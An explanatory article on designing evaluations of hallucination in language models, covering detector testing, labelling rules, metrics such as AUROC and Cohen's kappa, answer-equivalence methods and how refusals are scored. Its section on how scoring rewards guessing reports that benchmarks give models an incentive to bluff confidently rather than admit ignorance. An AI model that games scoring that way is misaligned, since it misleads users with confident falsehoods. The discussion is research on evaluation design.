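# Designing evaluations of factuality and hallucination in language models

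## How hallucination detectors are tested

A hallucination is fluent language model output that is false or unsupported. A language model writes by choosing one likely fragment of text after another, and an invented author or a wrong date reads as smoothly as a correct one. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) note that older and weaker models often produced obvious nonsense, whereas errors in modern output are much harder to spot.

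Researchers have built hallucination detectors, which score a model's answer by how likely it is to be hallucinated. An application can then withhold the answer, warn the user or look the matter up. Papers that propose a new detector usually claim that it beats earlier ones, based on a fairly standard test. The test has one weak point, which is that it requires deciding which answers really were hallucinated, and most published tests use another automatic method to do this.

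### The procedure

A test starts with questions that already have written answers, called reference answers, which are often only a few words long. TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) are three public question sets that are often used. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) withheld the passages because models at the time made too few mistakes to study when given them.

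Next, the generator, a language model, answers the questions. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used one answer per question at temperature 0.1, which is close to the generator's most likely answer, and ten more at temperature 1.0. The detectors judge the first answer. Those that measure how much the answers vary use the other ten.

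A label source then marks each examined answer as hallucinated or sound. The source can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so it is usually a formula or a second language model that compares the answer with the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the labeling rules in earlier papers and finds little consistency. One paper labels an answer sound if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, is above 0.3, while others use a threshold of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The rule can also change within one paper. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses word overlap for SQuAD and a judge (a language model prompted to label answers) for its three other question sets.

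Detector tests also need a rule for labelling refusals. When a generator replies that it does not know, *The Illusion of Progress* counts the reply as hallucinated, while *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a detector that works across several models, counts it as not hallucinated. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, excludes such replies. In one of the Wrocław team's runs, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of NQ-Open's 3,610 questions, so nearly a fifth of the labels depended on this rule.

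The detector then scores the same answers without seeing the references. This keeps the test realistic, since a user who already had the right answer would not need a detector. The tester then compares the scores with the labels. A good detector gives high scores to the answers marked as hallucinated and low scores to the rest.

The labels have two uses. The first is to measure a generator's hallucination rate, the share of its answers that are hallucinated, which doesn't require a detector. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a human annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models with public weights, and the rates were 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 44.7% for Llama-3-8B and 51.0% for Mistral-7B. The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 30.3% on TriviaQA. The second use is to test a detector by comparing its scores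 with the labels to see how well it finds the hallucinated answers. How often a generator hallucinates does not determine how hard its hallucinations are to detect.

### What detectors measure

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the generator they need. Some need only its text, while others need the probabilities it assigned to its tokens or its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally to produce each token. Companies that sell a model as a service often provide little beyond the text, which is one reason so much of this research uses small open models.

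Perplexity is the simplest detector based on probabilities. If an answer has T tokens and the generator gave token t the probability p_t, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were under the model, and a high value is treated as a sign of hallucination. An answer whose tokens each had probability 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens each had probability 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. But a true answer with unusual phrasing also contains improbable tokens, so perplexity reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact.

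Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove the second kind of doubt. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each follows from the other. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all land in one group. It then measures the spread over the groups. In the version that needs only text, p_c is the fraction of samples in group c, and

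semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c.

If ten samples all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30, the maximum. (The standard version weights each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally.) If the generator has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is also 0 and the answer looks safe. The method's inventors state this limitation openly and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

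Some detectors measure the same instability in the hidden states. In Li and colleagues' implementation, EigenScore averages the hidden states of each sampled answer into one vector, then computes how widely the vectors scatter. The score is the mean logarithm of the singular values of their covariance matrix, so computing it doesn't require comparing the answers' texts.

Trained probes also use hidden states, but they are small classifiers, sometimes just logistic regressions, fitted to examples of hallucinated and sound answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a variant that is trained to predict semantic entropy instead, so it doesn't need repeated sampling after training. Ordinary probes need labels for both training and testing. Li and colleagues fit theirs on 60% of each dataset and test on 20%, and the same judge labels both parts. If that judge makes a systematic mistake,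 a probe can learn the mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it.

A language model judge can also serve as a detector. The tester shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. In self-evaluation, the judge is the same model that generated the answer, and the probability it assigns to "false" is the detector's score. Detection is much harder than labeling because a judge used to produce labels sees the reference answer, while a judge used as a detector does not.

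### Comparing scores with labels

The usual measures are calculated from a table of four counts. Throughout, a "positive" is an answer marked as hallucinated. The counts below come from a study by Valjakka and colleagues and compare a judge's labels with a human annotator's. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, labelled 300 answers by Llama-3-8B under one of three prompts. The study reports 24 false positives and 24 false negatives, and the other two counts follow from the share of answers that the human marked as hallucinated.

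| | Human: hallucinated | Human: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 110 (true positives, TP) | 24 (false positives, FP) |
| Judge: sound | 24 (false negatives, FN) | 142 (true negatives, TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm, a sound answer with the label "hallucinated". A false negative is a miss. Three ratios summarise the table:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 110/134, or 0.82;
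- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged: also 110/134, or 0.82;
- true-negative rate = TN / (TN + FP), the share of sound answers left alone: 142/166, or 0.86.

Papers have to state which class is positive because they differ in their choice. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark of detectors, defines precision and recall with hallucination as the positive class, as here. *CHORD* labels sound answers 1 and hallucinated ones 0, so computing recall on it with label 1 as the positive class gives the true-negative rate as defined in this table.

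Judge and human agree on 252 of the 300 answers, or 84%. That sounds better than it is, since two labellers who guessed at random would agree fairly often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Both mark 134 of the 300 answers as hallucinated, so p_e = (134/300)² + (166/300)² = 0.506, and kappa = (0.84 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The correction grows when one label dominates: two labellers who each say "sound" nine times in ten, at random, agree 82% of the time with a kappa of zero.

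The example also shows that labels can give an accurate hallucination rate and still be unreliable for testing a detector. The judge's rate exactly matches the human one because its false alarms and misses cancel, but a detector tested against its labels would be compared with 48 wrong ones.

Most detectors give a graded score rather than a yes or no, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold the tester sets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold, and most papers on detectors report it as their main metric. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a hallucinated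 and a sound answer, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks hallucinated answers against correct ones, not on the share of answers that are hallucinated, so it can overstate how well the detector works in practice. At a threshold where recall and the true-negative rate are both 0.8, a detector's precision is also 0.8 if half of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. If only 100 are, the detector catches 80 of them but raises 180 false alarms, and its precision falls to 0.31.

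Published AUROCs vary a lot with the set-up. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, using models that are now old. In Li and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the same method averaged between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering, depending on the generator. The two studies used different generators, questions, numbers of samples (ten in the first, five in the second), models for grouping answers by meaning, and label sources, so the gap can't safely be attributed to any one of these. Detectors with deeper access to the generator are not necessarily better. With Llama-3.2-3B as generator, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.661 for detectors that use text alone, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use internal states.

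The label source needs particular scrutiny because its errors change a detector's measured performance even when the detector stays the same. In the four-answer example, if the label source mistakes the sound answer scored 0.5 for a hallucination, every remaining pair is in the right order and AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1. If it instead mistakes the hallucinated answer scored 0.9 for a sound one, AUROC drops to 0.33.

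The Wrocław team labelled Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open once with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and once with a judge. Under the ROUGE-L labels, 7.8% of the answers were correct, compared with 39.0% under the judge's. Perplexity, tested as a detector on those same answers, had an AUROC of 0.852 against the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 against the judge's. The first result would make it a useful detector, while the second is not far from guessing. The detector's scores can't show which AUROC to believe, because that depends on which labels are right.

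## What counts as a hallucination

An evaluation needs a criterion for hallucination before anyone can judge whether its labels are right, and researchers use at least two. Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains anything that a given text, such as a source document or a reference answer, does not support. Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains something false. Many answers get the same label under both criteria, so evaluation designers can easily intend to measure one and measure the other instead.

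### The two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues write both criteria as formulas. Take an answer a and the set R of reference answers to its question, and split a into claims, the separate statements it makes. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. The label is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one:

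y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c;

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true.

"Verifiable" means specific enough to check, like a name, a date or a number. The formulas differ over claims the reference never mentions. Such a claim lacks support, which is enough for y_faith. But the reference doesn't contradict it, so y_fact depends on whether the claim is true.

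SimpleQA supplies a convenient example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced this set of 4,326 short questions at OpenAI. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". The four cases that Valjakka and colleagues distinguish then look like this:

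| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | sound | sound |
| Wout Weghorst, in the 60th minute | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Virgil van Dijk | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Wout Weghorst, in the 83rd minute | hallucinated | sound |

The answer that gives the 60th minute fails under both criteria, even though the name is right, because both apply to the answer as a whole. The last answer correctly says that Weghorst scored in the 83rd minute, but the reference contains only his name. This is the only answer for which the two criteria give different labels.

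If the reference is correct, any answer that counts as a hallucination under factual correctness also counts as one under faithfulness, but the reverse doesn't hold. Such an answer contains a claim that is false or contradicts the reference, and a correct reference can't support either kind of claim. An evaluation that aims at factual correctness but labels by faithfulness will therefore produce extra false alarms, and more of them for a generator that tends to elaborate than for a terse one. Valjakka and colleagues class the usual word-overlap rules as faithfulness labels, along with prompts that ask whether an answer means the same as the reference, since none of these requires evidence beyond the reference. In their experiment, most judges agreed more closely with the human labels when the prompt described factual correctness instead.

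### When to use each criterion

Faithfulness suits tasks where the user wants to know what a particular text says. A contract summary that adds a true remark about contract law still misreports the contract. Faithfulness also suits retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and the generator answers from them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of such answers. Annotators labelled a sentence unfaithful if the source contradicted it or did not mention it.

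That rule is fair for TRIVIA+ because its sources are long, with a median of about 2,800 characters, and the generator was supposed to answer from them. A two-word reference answer, by contrast, omits nearly everything true about its subject, so a detail's absence from it is very weak evidence of a mistake. For open questions, which the generator answers from what it learned in training, factual correctness is usually the better target.

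The term "extrinsic hallucination" can mislead because papers define it differently. Chen and colleagues call output that is inconsistent with the source an intrinsic hallucination and output that the source can't verify an extrinsic one. By that definition, the 83rd minute is extrinsic even though it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which would exclude the 83rd minute.

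### Outdated sources and changed facts

Suppose a company handbook gives an office's old address, and a model working from the handbook gives the new one. A test of faithfulness to the handbook would label this true answer a hallucination and accept the old address. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to stated evidence, which may be a supplied source, retrieved documents or world knowledge at a particular time. In these terms, the handbook contradicts the new address, and today's world knowledge supports it.

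The faithfulness label is correct if the application is meant to report what the handbook says, but if it is meant to get visitors to the right building, someone should replace the handbook or change the criterion. Chen and colleagues note that faithfulness covers factual errors only if the context is accurate.

The formula for factual correctness handles a changed fact no better. It sets y_fact = 1 for any claim that contradicts the reference, even if the claim is true. If a reference names last year's champion, an answer naming this year's counts as hallucinated. If "true" means true today, an answer naming last year's does too, so no specific answer passes. The human annotators in the same study would pass last year's champion and flag this year's, because they are instructed to consult outside sources only when the reference doesn't settle a claim.

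Dropping the contradiction clause would solve this, but evaluators would then have to check every claim against outside evidence. Test makers more often avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change. Wei and colleagues didn't allow a question about a character's current partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy*, but did allow one about her partner in season 13. They also barred question writers from just adding "as of 2023". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, similarly limits one of its parts to static facts and questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. This works well for trivia, but we learn little from these tests about how a generator handles facts that change.

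### What "true" means

One objection to using factual correctness as a criterion is that evaluators have no direct access to the truth. Valjakka and colleagues concede this by defining a "true" claim as one that an annotator judged correct under a written protocol. Annotators started from the reference, then turned to Wikipedia and general web searches. They could use AI fact-checking as an aid but not as the sole basis for a label. A critic could reply that this only measures faithfulness to a larger and less well-defined source.

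Even carefully checked benchmarks contain some questions with unreliable reference answers. Wei and colleagues had two people answer each SimpleQA question independently and kept it only if they agreed. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% had real problems, such as reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google first cut the set to 1,218 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing topics and applying other filters. They then dropped 101 of these (8.3%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The earlier filters may explain part of the gap between 2.8% and 8.3%, since they favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and good models tend to be marked wrong when the reference answer is bad.

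The two criteria still differ despite this objection. Under faithfulness, a claim is hallucinated if the evidence lacks it, whereas factual correctness requires the annotator to look the claim up, which turns up support for the 83rd minute but not the 60th. The protocol is also fairly reproducible. A second annotator working independently gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. This agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, since both annotators may have read the same mistaken web page.

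Specific claims that a search neither confirms nor refutes, such as an obscure person's birthday, are harder to classify. Under a literal reading of y_fact, such a claim is flagged because no annotator has judged it true, but annotators following the written procedure would not flag it, because they flag only claims they find to be false. Invented details about obscure subjects are a typical kind of hallucination, so an evaluation needs to state which rule it follows, which sources its annotators may use, and when they checked.

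### Vague and hedged answers

"One of the strikers" is a true but unhelpful answer to the question about the Dutch goal. A strict test of faithfulness would flag it because the reference doesn't give Weghorst's position. Valjakka and colleagues' protocol would label it "sound", because it treats vague and incomplete answers as hallucinated only if they contradict the reference or contain a specific falsehood. A "sound" label therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is helpful.

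An evaluation needs to state how much error it allows in numerical answers. Otherwise, a close answer may be counted as contradicting the reference. SimpleQA's original grading prompt required answers to match the reference to its last significant figure, so the grader marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as incorrect because the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference, allowing no error for small counts, about 1% for medium quantities and about 5% for very large ones.

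Hedged falsehoods are more contentious. Neither formula includes confidence, so the label for "I think it was van Dijk, but I'm not sure" depends on whether the hedged part counts as a claim. Wei and colleagues grade this answer as incorrect. Valjakka and colleagues' judge prompt for factual correctness gives the same result because the judge checks whether the core answer conflicts with the reference before checking whether the answer expresses uncertainty.

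Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because a hedge prompts the reader to check and a confident error does not. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

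The argument is persuasive for an application meant to warn users. But if hedged errors are left out of the count, a generator could lower its hallucination rate by beginning every answer with "I think". Kim and colleagues recommend reporting hedged errors as a separate category, which prevents this.

Their formal labels are harder to use for testing a detector, because each label applies to a question rather than to a single answer. They ask the model the question again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If every answer is wrong and at least one expresses uncertainty, the question is labelled "expressed uncertainty", even if the original answer was a confident error. If the original answer was "I don't know" and any variant produces the right answer, the question is labelled a "semantic illusion", one of their two types of hallucination. A detector that examines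 only the original answer would then have to flag "I don't know" as a hallucination.

### Refusals

A plain refusal makes no claims, so neither formula can flag it. Valjakka and colleagues' protocol accordingly labels "I am not sure" as sound. *The Illusion of Progress* takes the opposite approach. Its human annotators sorted answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and the researchers then merged the last two categories. The judge's labels and the human labels both use the merged category, so comparing them can't show whether merging was sensible.

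If the only labels are "hallucinated" and "sound", either label for refusals has absurd consequences. A generator that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 100% if refusals count as hallucinated and 0% if they count as sound. The choice also affects how detectors are scored. Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors flag expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Flagged refusals would therefore tend to give those detectors some easy successes under the first rule and false alarms under the second.

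SimpleQA avoids the dilemma with three grades:

- correct: the answer contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it;
- incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge;
- not attempted: the answer doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it.

These grades do not measure factual correctness in the sense of y_fact. "Wout Weghorst, in the 60th minute" is graded correct even if the minute is wrong, because it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. Haas and colleagues make this rule explicit in their revised prompt, instructing the grader to ignore additional information unless it contradicts the reference. The rule is sensible for testing whether a model knows the answer, but it misses false details that a hallucination test should catch.

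Other papers reuse the grades but define them differently. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, has a judge grade answers to SimpleQA as incorrect if they are incomplete or add any false claim. Under that rule, the 60th-minute answer would change from correct to incorrect, and an incomplete answer could change from not attempted to incorrect. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, although both would appear as SimpleQA in a results table.

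Real refusals can also be less clear-cut than "I don't know". Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each answer ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact number. They treat this as a soft refusal and added examples to the prompt so that the grader would consistently mark such replies as not attempted. Yet if the reference is right, the reply contains a specific false claim about the show, which y_fact would flag.

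They also changed the rule for answers that list several candidates. Such an answer now counts as an attempt only if it identifies one candidate as the most likely. Otherwise it counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing several guesses.

### How scoring rewards guessing

How evaluations treat refusals matters beyond detector tests, because developers train and choose models partly by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring is one reason hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess is right with probability q, guessing earns q points on average and refusing earns zero, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever q is above zero. In their comparison, a model that guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise similar model that always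 admits it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which does not follow from its own formula.)

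Under ordinary scoring, the incentive to guess follows from arithmetic. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in real models this incentive explains, because the paper supports that step with a review of benchmarks, not a training experiment. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, because they leave out how serious an error is and the many ways to express uncertainty without refusing to answer.

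A third grade doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because someone still has to combine the grades into a score. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With n questions, a attempts and c correct answers, it simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + a).

Answering one more question with a guess raises a model's expected F-score if the guess has a probability of being right greater than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.40 therefore gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right, even though most such guesses could be wrong. Wei and colleagues note that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

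Results from Haas and colleagues show how much the rule can matter. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and attempted 94.6%, so 43.7% of its answers were incorrect. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% correctly but attempted just 35.5%, so 16.3% were incorrect. Both models date from 2025 and have since had successors, but the comparison still illustrates the point. If we treat incorrect answers as hallucinated, the hallucination rates are:

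| Replies graded "not attempted" | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| count as hallucinated | 49.1% | 80.8% |
| count as sound | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| are left out | 46.2% | 45.9% |

GPT-5 looks far better under the first rule and far worse under the second. If refusals are excluded, the models nearly tie, and 1,000 questions are far too few to tell which is better. Excluding refusals also hides the main difference between the models, which is how often they answered.

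With a penalty of p points per wrong answer, GPT-5 scores 50.9 − 43.7p per hundred questions and Claude Opus 4 scores 19.2 − 16.3p. GPT-5 leads when p is below about 1.16, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 54%, and Claude Opus 4 leads above that. But neither model was told of a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because a model told the penalty for errors may refuse more or less often.

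## Deciding whether two short answers mean the same

Labelling an answer for faithfulness or factual correctness usually starts by comparing it with the reference. Two answers to the same question are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing, whatever their wording. As answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra" are equivalent, but "Sydney" is not equivalent to either. People see this at once, but an automatic label source needs a procedure. Most researchers either count shared words, compare word vectors, test whether one answer follows from the other, or ask a judge.

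### Word overlap

Exact match, the strictest form of word comparison, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference. Programs usually lowercase both texts and remove punctuation and articles first. Exact match suited older systems that copied short phrases from a passage, but it rejects correct answers from models that answer in sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) checked answers to 301 NQ-Open questions from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model's accuracy was 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% according to human annotators.

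ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarisation, gives partial credit. A program finds the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words, the answer n words and the reference k words, then

precision = L/n, recall = L/k,

ROUGE-L = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2L/(n + k).

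Precision and recall here count words within one answer, unlike a detector's precision and recall. The usual threshold for counting an answer as correct is 0.3.

Suppose the generator replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the reference is "Canberra". The texts share one word, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. Now suppose the question is which battle William of Normandy won in 1066, the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and the generator replies "the Battle of Naseby", which took place in 1645. Three of the four words match in order, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75, and the wrong answer passes easily.

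The Canberra case follows from a general rule. If a correct answer contains the whole reference, L equals k and the score is 2k/(n + k). This is below 0.3 when

2k < 0.3(n + k), or n > (1.7/0.3)k ≈ 5.7k.

A one-word reference therefore allows a correct answer of at most five words, and a two-word reference allows eleven. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit drops to three times the length of the reference. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied with a twelve-word sentence naming Jane Austen and 1813. This reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, against the reference "1813". Such length penalties were the most common type of ROUGE error in that study.

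Labels near the threshold can depend on trivial choices in the code. If the program removes articles, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shrinks to five words, its score rises to 0.33 and it passes. In another example from the Wrocław team, the answer "23 episodes" scores exactly 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". Among the earlier papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed, one required a score above 0.5 and another required at least 0.5, so this wrong answer would fail in the first and pass in the second.

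Lowering the threshold accepts more long correct answers, but also more wrong ones. Valjakka and colleagues searched for the thresholds that best matched their human labels and found values between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the generator. At 0.07, an answer that contains a one-word reference can be up to 27 words long and still pass. But a wrong answer of twenty words that shares only "the" with the reference "the Battle of Hastings" also passes, with a score of 2/24, or about 0.08.

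Evaluators can also collect more references and keep the best score. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) measured how this affects token F1, which is similar to ROUGE-L but ignores word order. Three systems tested on SQuAD each gained about 7.5 points when the scorer compared the same answers with all the available references, up to six per question, instead of one. But no practical number of references covers every correct phrasing, and word overlap gives zero to "0.5–1.4 m" against the equivalent "50–140 cm".

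### Embedding similarity

BERTScore measures how similar the words in two texts are, rather than counting exact matches. A language model first converts every token of both texts into an embedding, a vector that reflects the token and its context. The program then compares each answer token's embedding with each reference token's embedding using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Precision is the average of each answer token's highest similarity to any reference token. Recall is calculated the same way for the reference tokens, and the final score combines the two as ROUGE-L does.

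BERTScore can give credit for synonyms. For example, "elevation" and "relief" are both acceptable answers when the question is what a topographic map shows. ROUGE-L gives "elevation" a score of zero against "relief", while BERTScore can recognise that the words are related.

The weakness arises because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both appear after "flew to" and before "Australia", so their vectors are close, even though swapping one for the other makes a true answer false. This matters a great deal for question answering, because a model that gets an answer wrong usually still gives the right type of answer, such as another city or another year.

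In an invented but plausible example, a word matches itself at 0.95 (the contexts differ slightly), "Naseby" matches "Hastings" at 0.80, and the filler words of a sentence match a lone place name at 0.70. "The Battle of Naseby" then scores (3 × 0.95 + 0.80)/4, or 0.91. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.74, so it scores 0.83. The best BERTScore thresholds that Valjakka and colleagues found were 0.84 and 0.85. With either, the wrong battle would pass and the right capital would fail, just as with ROUGE-L.

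The harmless filler words in this example still lower the score. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) likewise reports that extra information in an answer easily sways BERTScore. Some papers instead turn each whole answer into one vector and compare the two vectors. The thresholds they use range from 0.5 to 0.9 in Valjakka and colleagues' review. Comparing whole answers doesn't solve the problem of similar names, since two sentences that differ only in a city are still very similar.

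### Entailment

A text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Entailment models estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. A short answer such as "Canberra" can't be true or false on its own, so it has to be combined with the question, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

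Entailment has a direction, so an evaluator can require that the reference entail the answer, that the answer entail the reference, or both. The table shows what a perfect entailment model would return for five answers to the question about Australia's capital, with "Canberra" as the reference.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Reference entails answer | Answer entails reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
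| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | yes | yes | sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1913 | 0.40 | no | yes | sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1813 | 0.40 | no | yes | hallucinated |
| An Australian city | 0 | yes | no | sound |
| Sydney | 0 | no | no | hallucinated |

An entailment test gives the right result in the two cases where word overlap failed. It accepts the full sentence about Canberra and rejects "the Battle of Naseby", because neither of the two battle answers entails the other.

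Valjakka and colleagues used the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and labelled an answer hallucinated if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. This tests faithfulness to the reference, so even a perfect model will reject an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, such as a founding date. Changing the threshold can't fix this in principle, because the low probability is correct. In their experiment the best threshold was 0.01 for all three generators, which means accepting any answer that the model gave at least a 1% chance of being entailed.

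Reversing the direction accepts both the true date and the false one, because "Canberra, founded in 1813" still implies that the capital is Canberra. Requiring entailment both ways, the usual formal test of equivalence, rejects both dates. An evaluator could also use the model's third output and flag only answers that the reference contradicts. This catches "Sydney" and doesn't flag the true date or the vague answer, but it misses the false date. No rule of this kind can separate the two dates, because the reference doesn't include a founding date.

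### Acceptable substitutes

Strict two-way equivalence is also more than most evaluators want, since an answer can improve on a terse reference. Bulian and colleagues therefore proposed an asymmetric definition, which they call answer equivalence. A candidate is acceptable in place of the reference if

- it contains at least the same relevant information, given the question and the passage;
- it adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

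One question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California, apart from sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", and "rain" is not acceptable because it drops the important word, "infrequent". For another question, raters accepted the longer answer "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference had only "HIV/AIDS".

The researchers collected over 23,000 human ratings comparing candidate answers to SQuAD questions with reference answers. Raters first decided whether the candidate was completely different from the reference. If not, they decided whether it could replace the reference without losing important information or adding misleading or superfluous material. If it couldn't, they recorded which of these problems it had. They judged 55% of the pairs that failed exact match to be equivalent.

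Bulian and colleagues then trained BEM, a small classifier built on the language model BERT, to predict these ratings from the question, the reference and the candidate. BEM clearly improved on token F1, but its training answers were all phrases copied from a passage, so they seldom contained invented details. In a small experiment on answers from generative models, BEM generally accepted more specific answers, such as a more precise date. It could not check whether the extra detail was true, so it would probably accept Canberra with either founding date.

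Answer equivalence as defined does separate the two dates, because 1813 is misleading and 1913 isn't. But to apply the definition, a rater has to know or look up when Canberra was founded.

### Asking a judge

Researchers now tend to use a large language model to label answers, partly because its training data includes text about subjects such as Canberra. The evaluator gives the model a prompt containing the question, the reference answer, the generator's answer, instructions and the required form of the verdict. Early prompts had almost no instructions. Kamalloo and colleagues supplied the question and both answers and simply asked whether the generator's answer was correct.

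Later prompts specify in more detail which answers count as the same. The prompt for science problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts 6.69 for 6.7, an equivalent algebraic expression, another name for the same compound, or the same quantity in other units. The Wrocław team's prompt instead gives four graded examples: one wrong name, two refusals and one correct answer with harmless extra words. None shows a correct answer with a false detail, so the judge must decide how to grade "Canberra, founded in 1813" without an example to follow.

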